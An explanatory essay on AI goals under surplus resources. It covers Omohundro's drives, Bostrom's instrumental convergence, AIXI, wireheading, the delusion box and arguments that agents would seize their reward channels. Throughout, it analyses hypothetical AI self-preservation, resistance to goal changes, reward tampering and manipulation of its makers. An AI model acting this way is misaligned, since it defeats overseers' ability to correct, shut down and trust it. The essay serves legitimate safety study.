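# What an AI with surplus resources would pursue: goals about its own inputs, self-protection and other self-directed uses

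## What is being asked when we ask what an AI would do with surplus resources?

An artificial intelligence (AI) has surplus resources when it has more computing power, energy, matter or time than it needs for its task or to survive in competition with others. What it does with the surplus depends on its goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed this question since the 2000s, mostly with very capable future systems in mind. One long-standing worry is that a goal that is easy to write down will often turn out to concern the AI's own inputs. The AI would then spend its surplus on making sure it keeps receiving a certain number or picture, rather than on anything its makers wanted.

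### Agents, utility and reward

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on those surroundings in pursuit of a goal. A person is an agent, and a thermostat is one too on a generous reading. Another example is a household machine that cooks and cleans for its owner. The owner shows how satisfied they are by setting a dial on the kitchen wall by hand, from 0 to 10, and a camera on the machine points at the dial. The camera's picture is the machine's input. The camera and its cable form the input channel, the physical path by which observations reach the agent.

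A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to, it has to weigh outcomes by how likely it thinks they are. The philosopher Adam Bales gives the standard formula in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023):

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ)

Here *a* is an action and each *s* is a way the world might be. Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* when the world is that way. Suppose the machine's utility is the figure on the dial. A familiar stew will certainly produce a 6. A new curry has an even chance of producing a 10 or a 4, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and a machine that maximises expected utility cooks the curry. For predicting behaviour, as Bales notes, it is enough that the machine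 acts as if it had done this calculation. When applied to an AI, "wants" and "prefers" likewise describe only a pattern of choice and don't imply feelings.

Reward, by contrast, is a number that a training process or an environment sends to a learning agent to score its behaviour. Every evening, the makers of the household machine might copy the dial reading into a training program, which would then make that day's behaviour more or less likely in future. Whether the trained machine ends up caring about the reward itself is an empirical question.

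A final goal is one an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Getting electricity is an instrumental goal for the household machine because it needs power to cook.

### What surplus reveals

Suppose three such machines look identical but have different final goals. The first values a high reading on the dial, the second values a satisfied owner, and the third values counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, an example from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) of what an artificial mind could care about. Each machine has just enough electricity for the housework, and the owner scraps any machine that lets the dial fall. All three cook dinner, including the third, because it could not count sand if it were scrapped.

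Competition also makes agents with different goals behave alike. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that rivals have an incentive to find and exploit any way in which an agent wastes resources by its own standards, so markets and natural selection both push agents towards efficient behaviour. An agent under that pressure has little left over for anything that does not help it compete. If each of the three machines had a thousand times the electricity and a guaranteed home, their goals would lead them to do different work, and an observer could start to tell them apart.

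This holds only if the surplus is real from the machine's own point of view. A machine that expects an inspection still has a reason to cook, however much electricity it has. Resources left over from the task may also still be needed for the machine's goal. Once the house is clean, the owner sees electricity to spare, but the sand-counter has a use for all of it until it has counted the last grain.

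For that reason it is better to ask about marginal value, meaning how much one more unit of resources would help achieve a given goal. In the model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), extra resources can only widen an agent's options, so they never hurt. They have positive value when the best plan the agent could hope to carry out includes an action it cannot take without them.

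How an agent would divide its resources follows from the same idea. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, calls this the resource balance principle and illustrates it with the body. If a slightly larger heart would do more good than slightly larger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' space until a little more of either would help equally. In an example with invented numbers, the household machine's first unit of energy spent on cooking adds 5 to expected utility, the second 2 and the third 0.1. The first unit spent on a lock for the charging socket adds 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.2. A machine with two units spends both on cooking and leaves the socket unlocked. Given five, it spends the other three on the lock, because a third unit of cooking would add less than any of them. The machine's goal and the value of the lock have not changed, but a use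 that received nothing under scarcity now receives the whole surplus.

Even a goal that seems easy to finish can work this way. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as checking sacrifices nothing that matters to it and no alternative has higher expected utility.

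The possible uses of a surplus sort roughly as follows.

| Use of the next unit | What the household machine might do |
|---|---|
| More of the task | Cook better meals, clean more often |
| Protecting itself or its inputs | Store backups, guard the camera and the dial |
| Enlarging or copying itself | Add processors, build a second machine |
| Controlling its own inputs | Fix the needle at 10 |
| Pursuits it values for themselves | Count sand, compute digits of pi |

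The rows overlap, and an observer can learn more from some than from others. Backups and extra processors are useful for almost any goal, so seeing a machine build them reveals very little about what it is for. Seeing it glue down the needle reveals much more. The machine that goes on cooking may be the hardest to interpret, since it could be doing so for the owner's sake or to avoid being scrapped.

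### Omohundro's drives

The best-known argument about what AIs would do with resources concerns protection and growth. It comes from Stephen Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

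Omohundro assumes only that an AI has a goal, can foresee some of the effects of its actions, and picks actions that it expects to serve the goal. Some of those actions change the AI itself. A better algorithm would help the AI for the whole of its future, so it has a strong reason to look for one. But a careless change might alter the goal, and then every later action would serve something else. An AI that modifies itself therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and state it explicitly. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies. In the talk, he gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel without ever improving its position. An agent with no such weaknesses, he argues, behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.

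The drives follow from there. Self-protection is the simplest. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces it to the idea that a chess player that is switched off plays no chess, so it should try to stay on. An agent would protect its goal for a similar reason. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot would also have reason to copy itself and spread the copies out, so that no single accident could end its play. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and with more of these it can pursue almost any goal better. An abstract on the website of Self-Aware Systems (2007) adds that almost all systems would protect their "utility measurement systems" from corruption.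 In the kitchen example, these would be the camera and perhaps the dial.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might trim its utility function if storing it took up too much space, or add a desire for revenge to deter attackers. The argument also does not apply to a program that cannot represent its own shutdown. An ordinary chess engine, for example, searches only board positions, and none of them represents the engine being switched off.

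The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that a competent AI would act as if it maximised expected utility. In Bales's reconstruction, agents whose preferences obey four axioms act this way, and an agent that breaks an axiom is supposedly open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss, which a competent AI would avoid. But nobody has found such a series for the axiom of continuity, which requires, roughly, that an agent will risk a bad outcome for a good one if the risk is small enough. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance, which is odd but does not guarantee a loss. Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands, although he thinks more modest versions may succeed. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, also identifies a key assumption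 in the idea that AIs will seek to recast their goals as a utility function. It adds that some people show no desire to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, which should count as evidence against his view if people who have that desire count as evidence for it.

This weakens the prediction that all advanced AIs will converge on one architecture. It weakens the case for self-protection less, because that case requires only an agent that looks ahead, prefers outcomes in which its goal is met, and sees that it can do more to achieve that goal while it is running.

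### Bostrom's two theses

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave a version of the argument that relies less on the mathematics of utility. He separated two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would recognise some goals as mistaken. The thesis is also a claim about what is possible, and does not imply that every goal is equally easy to build into a machine or equally likely to arise in one.

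According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same goals as means to their final goals, because doing so would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. As examples, Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

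Much of this is Omohundro's list, but Bostrom makes important refinements. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also argues that for software, keeping the goal intact is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can duplicate itself may have no particular reason to preserve any one copy, provided that something with the same goal carries on.

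He rejects the suggestion that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with modest resources. Extra computing power could run its mind faster and for longer, or support more lives, real or simulated, and it could turn extra matter into backups and defences. If self-reproducing space probes let it expand with very little effort, even marginal benefits would justify doing so. But an agent without an easy way to expand may not find growth worthwhile, and neither may one whose competitors have already taken the available resources.

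Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats Omohundro's and Bostrom's work as a single theory of final and instrumental goals and examines its weaknesses, including what he calls the messy case of human motivations. That case suggests that real agents' goals may not divide neatly into ends and means. But even if the theory is entirely correct, instrumental convergence predicts only that a machine built to count grains of sand and one that values a satisfied owner will both want electricity, security and spare parts. Predicting what either will eventually do with them requires looking at the content of its final goal. As Omohundro put it, a wealth-seeking agent will devote its resources to earning money and an altruistic one to world peace.

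### "The dial reads 10" and "the owner is satisfied"

The most important question about the household machine's goal is whether it concerns the machine's inputs or the world beyond them. A sensory utility function is defined over the agent's own inputs, meaning its observations or a reward signal, as in "the dial reads 10". A world-state utility function is defined over the state of the world, regardless of the sensor readings, as in "the owner is satisfied".

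The difference between sensory and world-state utility functions shows up when two states of the world produce the same input. Let *o*(*s*) be the picture that the camera delivers when the world is in state *s*. A sensory utility function has the form U(*s*) = *f*(*o*(*s*)), so it must give *s* and *s*′ the same value whenever *o*(*s*) = *o*(*s*′). A world-state function can give them different values. Suppose the owner is delighted on Monday and turns the dial to 10, then is miserable on Tuesday while a strip of tape holds the needle at 10. The camera delivers the same picture on both days, so the sensory function values them equally, while the world-state function ranks Monday far above Tuesday.

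Strictly speaking, the needle's position is also a fact about the kitchen. "The dial reads 10" is short for "the picture shows a dial reading 10", and a photograph held in front of the lens would satisfy that just as well as the tape.

Both machines use the camera, but the one with the world-state goal treats the picture as evidence about the owner. It has a reason to repair a stuck dial, because the fault leaves it less informed about what it values. The machine with the sensory goal values the picture itself, so it has no reason to repair a dial stuck at 10. Tomasik (2014) draws much the same distinction between simple learners that optimise raw input and more sophisticated agents whose goals concern the external world as they believe it to be.

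Omohundro's talk already drew this distinction. A chess robot will have a register in memory that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is to make that number as large as possible, Omohundro points out, it can raise the number directly instead of playing chess, which is now called wireheading. His remedy was to state the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. That may be manageable for chess, since the rules define a win. Nobody has a comparable definition of a satisfied owner, whereas the dial already provides a number.

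## Why might an easily written goal be a goal about the AI's own inputs?

Suppose the makers of the household machine try to write its goal as a line of code. Every evening the machine reads the dial off the camera picture and stores the figure in a register, a fixed location in its memory. If the goal is sensory, the makers can write "maximise the sum of this register" and stop there. In symbols, with *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ for the observations on *n* evenings and *r*(*o*ᵢ) for the figure read from the *i*-th of them:

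U(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) = *r*(*o*₁) + … + *r*(*o*ₙ)

The makers installed everything on the right-hand side themselves, and they know the register's address.

"Make the owner satisfied" is a goal about the state of the world, U(*s*), and no register in the machine contains *s*. The machine has to infer *s* from its observations, which it does by building a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it responds to actions. It then needs a map φ from each state *m* of the model to the world state that *m* represents, so that it can rank actions by the expected value of U(φ(*m*)). The makers therefore have the extra work of defining satisfaction and specifying which part of the model represents the owner.

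Finding the owner in the model of a machine that learns from experience is hard because the model isn't finished when its makers write the goal, and they may not be able to read it even once it is. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that programmers can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand. They will usually understand a model they designed, but may not understand one the machine learned.

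Defining satisfaction is hard even for people who agree on who the owner is. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the similar example of teacher effectiveness, which nobody can measure directly. People infer it from evidence such as student ratings, and an agent that optimises the inferred figure may not optimise what they wanted. A definition taken from neuroscience may not solve the problem. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that a very powerful machine told to maximise human desire satisfaction could probably score higher by rewiring people to be content lying on the ground than by building a world that suits their present desires. This goal concerns the world rather than the machine's inputs, but in effect it makes the owner's brain the measuring device, which the machine can alter.

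Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, calls writing a goal about the world "strictly harder" than writing one about rewards. Anyone can rewrite a sum of rewards as a utility function, but a utility function about real patterns in the world has to be known in advance. The difference in difficulty is smaller when the makers build the world model by hand, as chess programmers do when they represent the board. The argument that goals about inputs are easier to write therefore applies mainly to machines that learn their own models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a way to write goals about the world for those machines too, as descriptions that would match the right objects once the machine had learned about them.

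### AIXI, an agent that values only a number it receives

The standard example of a goal over inputs is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, together with a reward *r*ₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which in slightly abbreviated form is:

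*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that would have produced the observations and rewards in question, given the agent's actions. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so one extra bit halves its weight. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life at cycle *m*. The alternating "max" and "Σ" represent planning. AIXI looks for the best action now, averaged over everything it might then perceive, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step.

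In a much simplified case, suppose AIXI runs the household machine and has two candidate programs. In one, 100 bits long, the reward follows the owner's satisfaction. In the other, 103 bits long, it follows the position of the dial. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight. Then the cat knocks the dial to 10 while the owner is shouting about a burnt dinner, and a reward of 10 arrives. The first program predicted a lower reward, so AIXI discards it and plans with the second from then on. AIXI has learned that its reward follows the dial, but its goal is the same as before, to maximise the sum of the *r*'s. It can learn exactly which patterns in the environment raise its reward, but it gives those patterns no value of their own. Heinisch therefore goes slightly too far in comparing AIXI to an agent that maximises bars on a screen and cannot connect them to any pattern in the environment.

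AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). But a badly chosen starting weighting can leave it following a poor policy indefinitely, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Nobody can build AIXI itself, since a computer can at best approach its choices through successive approximations. Scaled-down versions exist, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. The same formula covers all these games because it is not specific to any game, and whoever sets up the environment decides what the reward stands for.

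### Dewey's argument and the value learner

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that an agent rewarded for winning at chess has the goal of getting reward, and plays chess only because winning is the way to get reward in its present environment. Its trainers can try to ensure that reward arrives only when they get the outcome they want, but this changes the environment, not the agent's goal. If a better way to get reward becomes available, the agent has no reason left to play chess. Hutter's own list of what an AIXI-driven robot might do in society includes manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward.

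Dewey's first step away from reward was to let the agent maximise any function of its whole history of actions and observations. This class is so broad that every agent maximises some function in it just by behaving as it does. One such function equals 1 if every action in the history is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. So we can't predict how an agent will behave from knowing only that its goal is some function of its history. The worry about inputs has to rest on particular functions that are easy to write, such as the sum of a register.

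A goal about the register is a special case even among goals about inputs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) rigorously extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, partly because Wyeth and Hutter thought that an AI with a goal its users can specify might matter for safety. The class includes "knowledge-seeking" agents, which value surprise. Surprise is a fact about the agent's inputs and is fairly easy to define, but a dial stuck at 10 would soon stop surprising the agent.

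Dewey's main proposal was the value learner, an agent that is uncertain about which utility function it should be maximising and treats its experience as evidence. In simplified notation, it scores an action *a* as

V(*a*) = Σ P₁(*h* | *a*) · Σ P₂(U | *h*) · U(*h*)

where the first sum runs over possible complete histories *h* and the second over candidate utility functions U. P₁ is the agent's forecast of what will happen, and P₂ is the degree to which a history supports each candidate.

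Suppose the household machine considers two candidates. If the owner likes spicy food, curry is worth 10 and stew 4. If the owner likes mild food, curry is worth 2 and stew 8. When the candidates are equally likely, both meals have an expected value of 6. Then the owner turns the dial to 10 after a curry, and P₂ for the spicy candidate rises to 0.8. Curry is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and stew only 4.8. The dial reading has changed the machine's choice but has no value in itself. The machine would gain nothing by taping the needle at 10, provided that readings from a dial it has taped don't affect P₂.

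The difficulty now lies in that proviso. The makers no longer have to define satisfaction, but they must write down the candidates and say what counts as evidence for each. Suppose they let whatever the owner says about food settle the matter. The best meal for a spicy-food owner is worth 10 and the best for a mild-food owner only 8, so the machine can gain by talking the owner into saying "spicy". If P₂ were a correct inference about a fixed fact, no action could be expected to shift it in a chosen direction, but a hand-written rule may lack that property. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this problem, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that an agent might remove the mechanism that updates its utility function, because future updates would interfere with its present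 one.

Value learning therefore does not make the goal as easy to write as one about the register. Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine acts as programmed, and that the program may match its makers' intentions poorly. This applies to a rule about evidence as much as to a direct definition of satisfaction.

### When the world model changes

Even if the makers get φ right when they switch the machine on, it may stop being right later. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model contains. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region is as warm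 as before, but the terms of the goal no longer refer to anything in the agent's model. The agent cannot rank its plans until something translates the goal into the new model's terms.

A goal about sensory inputs avoids the crisis, because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the problem this way, but he is dissatisfied with the approach because builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

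De Blanc proposed instead finding the best map φ from the new model to the old one and using U(φ(*m*)), which scores each new state by the old state or states it corresponds to. A good pair of maps, one in each direction, should let the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and used a program to search for the maps that minimized the total.

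He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The agent kept its goal, with a utility of 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else.

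The example is an easy one because the agent can see when it is at the right end, and a goal of *seeing* the right end would have carried over just as well. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the map that de Blanc's program found would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The old goal doesn't settle whether the middle square should half count. "The owner is satisfied" seems closer to this case, since no single sensor reading identifies it. De Blanc presented his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped that others would develop better ones.

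### Can training point a goal at the world?

The goals discussed so far are ones that somebody writes down, but most current AI systems acquire whatever goals they have through training, which adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its outputs score better. In *AGI Ruin* (2022, MIRI edition), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky claims that training has the same bias towards inputs. He writes that there is no known way to use losses, sense data or rewards to make anything inside a system point at particular things in the environment, as opposed to "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

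His reason is that training can score only what reaches the scorer. Nobody knows how to score a webcam picture so that a good score guarantees the safety of the people out of shot. Human graders don't remove the problem, because an output that deceives them can earn the same score as one that deserves it. If the dial matched the owner's mood on every day of training, a machine that values the dial would have received the same scores as one that values the mood.

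Yudkowsky claims that developers have no reliable way to give a trained system goals about the world. He allows that an AI might acquire such goals by accident, and he concedes that humans ended up with goals that are at least partly about their environments.

The most serious reply concerns language models, which learn by predicting human writing. To predict it well, a model has to represent people, their intentions and whether they are satisfied. Today's chatbots can explain that taping a dial at 10 does not make anybody happy. If the concept is already in the network, the makers do not have to build φ by hand. They can describe the goal in English, or train the system until its choices depend on that concept. The reply also partly answers de Blanc's problem. People went on talking about temperature after physicists changed their minds about atoms, and a model trained on what people wrote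 can learn the ordinary concept along with both theories.

A machine that values only the dial would also benefit from an excellent concept of the owner's satisfaction, because satisfied owners turn the dial up. Having the concept therefore does not show that the machine's goal uses it. Somebody still has to connect the goal to the concept, and Yudkowsky's point about scoring applies to that step. But if the training data cannot distinguish the owner's satisfaction from the dial, they do not favour the dial either, and the result will depend on which is easier for the network to learn.

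Suppose engineers locate the activity in the network that represents "the owner is satisfied" and tell the machine to maximise it. That activity is a number inside the machine, so they have written another register goal, and a misleading photograph could satisfy it. A safer design would have the machine predict what each plan leads to and apply its *present* concept of satisfaction to the predicted world. A plan to tape the dial then scores badly, because the machine predicts that the owner will be unhappy. This design still depends on the quality of the concept. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be utterly alien. How well language models handle everyday talk about people is some evidence against this, but it is limited evidence about the strange cases that a powerful planner might seek out.

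The reply seriously weakens the idea that a goal about the world needs a hand-built definition of everything it mentions. It weakens Yudkowsky's narrower claim less, because a system can contain the right concept without anyone being able to ensure, or check, that its goal refers to that concept.

### Easy to write, easy to find, likely to be built

The specification argument shows that some goals about inputs are easy to *write*. It doesn't follow that training will easily find such goals, or that people are likely to build machines that have them, though these inferences are common.

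How easy a goal is to write depends on which variables the programmer can name. How easily training finds a goal depends on what the network already represents and which behaviour earned the score, because training changes the network bit by bit in whatever direction improves the score. "Be polite to the owner" would be very hard to define in code, yet a network that has read millions of conversations may need only a small adjustment to act on it. Yudkowsky's own list notes that evolution selected humans for a simple quantity, the spread of their genes, but humans do not explicitly pursue it. By the same reasoning, training on a simple reward need not produce an AI that wants reward, and experiments are needed to find out what training does select.

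People are likely to build what they find useful. Game-playing agents that maximise a score are both easy to write and useful, and people have built many of them. A household robot with the explicit goal of a high number in its own memory would be just as easy to write, but a maker who understood the argument would have little reason to sell it. The makers of today's leading systems mostly write no explicit utility function of either kind. Wyeth and Hutter observe that frontier systems are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning, or training by reward, still plays an important part. For reinforcement learning, developers often use people's judgements of the system's answers, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as an indirect measure of what developers want to reward. Developers therefore do use an easily computed number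 to score behaviour during training, but nobody has written it into the finished system as a goal.

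## Would an AI with such a goal take control of its inputs?

Suppose somebody builds the household machine with the register goal anyway, and one evening it tapes the dial at 10. The owner, who wanted dinner, would call this a breakdown. But the machine has met its goal as fully as it can, because the goal is only for the figure that reaches the register to be as high as possible. The goal never required that figure to measure anything. The term "wireheading" describes the act from the point of view of the makers, who meant the figure to measure something and find that it no longer does.

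Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain.

A different agent might tape the dial by mistake. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an agent that has a goal about the world but picks whichever action will make its own utility calculation return the highest figure afterwards. Suppose that, by the agent's goal, cooking leaves the world worth 7 and taping the dial leaves it worth 2, but taping the dial will fool the agent into calculating 10. The agent tapes the dial and gets 2 instead of 7. Its programmers can fix this by having it score the world it predicts, rather than the figure it predicts it will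 calculate. The same fix doesn't help with the register machine, because that machine hasn't made an error, and planning better only leads it to the tape sooner.

*Defining AI wireheading* reserves the term "wireheading" for gaining control of a narrow measurement channel, so some ways of raising a measured score don't count. One example is a school that teaches to the test by drilling pupils in particular skills and having them memorise facts, which teachers would do anyway. The school would be wireheading if it broke into the examiners' computer and changed the marks.

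### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of ideal agent would take control of their inputs if they could. Their agents plan as AIXI does. They placed a "delusion box" between each agent and its surroundings, which can change observations before they reach the agent. The agent writes the box's program, *d*, as part of its action. When the surroundings produce the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ). At the start, *d* passes everything through unchanged. In the kitchen, the box would be a screen in front of the camera lens that the machine can program to show anything. The box stands for any such shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out reward.

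Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future. The reinforcement-learning agent values a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. Let P be its degree of belief that it has a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth r̄ if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

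P > 1/(2 − r̄)

at the latest. With an average reward of 0.6, it needs to be about 71% sure. With an average of 0.95 it needs to be about 95% sure, since it has less to gain. The real threshold will often be lower, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. An agent whose goal is to see a clean kitchen might need five steps to clean it but only one to make the screen show a clean kitchen. It then uses the box if P exceeds 2^(1−5), or 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It blanks the screen because a blank screen is easier to predict than a kitchen with a cat in it.

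Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the delusion box alone. It wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and inputs it programmed itself don't help it do that. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the version that has to learn to end up behaving the same way.

This exception shows that a goal about inputs gives an agent a reason to take control of them only if it can produce the input it prefers for itself. The machine can forge a reading of 10, but a knowledge-seeking agent cannot surprise itself with the output of a program it has just written. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But if such an agent worked in a kitchen, it would have no particular interest in making dinner, and it might start a fire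 to learn from the result.

Of the three agents that use the box, only the reinforcement-learning agent can still see what is going on around it, because it can replace its reward and leave the rest of its input intact. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace the input itself, which blinds them. Their blindness matters once something in the kitchen can damage the machine.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and their agents are ideals that nobody could run on a computer. Even so, their conclusion about reward is hard to avoid for an agent that actually maximises the reward it receives. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives formal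 conditions under which an agent that sees only part of its surroundings does strictly better by controlling its reward channel than by doing its task. The paper then tests the idea on two small language models.

A machine can also use the delusion box without giving anything up or taking any risk, whereas a real dial has an owner, who may scrap any machine caught with the tape. Suppose the machine has a chance *p* of getting away with taping the dial. If it succeeds, it earns 1 every evening from then on, and if it fails, it earns nothing. Honest cooking earns r̄ an evening, so taping the dial is the better choice only if *p* is greater than r̄. A machine that earns 0.6 an evening from cooking and has a 0.5 chance of success will keep cooking. Spare computing power and time can reverse that decision without changing the machine's goal, because the machine can use them to search for a plan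 with better odds.

### An agent that has to work out what its reward means

Ring and Orseau's agents know what they value from the start. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an ideal agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Its makers send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what that is. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

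Cohen explains the set-up in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. To set aside measurement problems, he imagines a magic box displaying a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number still has to get from the box to the agent, so someone might point a camera at the box, run software that reads the digits, and pass the result to the agent as its reward.

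Two hypotheses now fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the box (the world hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the signal hypothesis). The two numbers have always matched, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the signal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The reward will always be 1, because that is how the makers wired the system. The household machine got much the same test by accident when the cat knocked its dial to 10. The makers can't arrange a test with the opposite result, because any correction they send is another signal.

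An example with invented numbers shows why the agent would try the card. Suppose it has 10,000 evenings left, earns 0.6 on each by honest work, and would earn 1 on each if it controlled what the camera sees. It thinks the signal hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true. Trying the card might lose it one evening's reward, at most 0.6, but the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40. The agent does not need to find the signal hypothesis likely, because it would gain so much if the hypothesis were true.

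### What the argument assumes

None of this can happen unless the agent thinks of the signal hypothesis. A chess engine that considers only board positions never will. A system that can model its surroundings as well as a person can would presumably think of it, since people do.

The agent also has to plan for the long term and see the value of an experiment. If it cared only about tonight's reward, the 10,000 evenings would not count, and the card would be worth at most 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004. It might still cheat if that raised tonight's reward, but it would not spend an evening finding out how.

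The argument would also fail if the agent started with a strong enough bias towards the world hypothesis. If it gave the signal hypothesis a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected gain from the card would fall to 0.4, less than the evening it might lose. An agent like AIXI, which favours short programs, has no obvious reason for such a bias, because both hypotheses require a program that simulates the whole room and differ only in whether the program reads the reward off the box or the camera.

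A system that has learned from human writing could be quite different. When a teacher writes "good" on an essay, nearly everybody understands that the teacher wants good essays, not more occasions to write "good". An agent that treats reward as evidence of what its makers want can use that background knowledge, and it learns nothing about their wishes from a reward it produced with its own card. It may be unable to disprove that they wanted only to send a signal, but it can find the idea absurd. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that tries to predict and maximise the reward it will receive than for one that tries to interpret it.

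The test must require little sacrifice from the agent, whichever hypothesis is true. Holding up a card meets that condition, but breaking into a locked cabinet with an alarm doesn't, so makers who keep the camera in such a cabinet increase the sacrifice needed to find out. To gain lasting control, the agent must also have some sequence of actions that would secure the camera. Without one, it would have a reason to take control but no way to do so. A program that can output only chess moves probably has no such sequence, but an agent that can send messages and hire people may well have one, and its makers would struggle to prove that it didn't.

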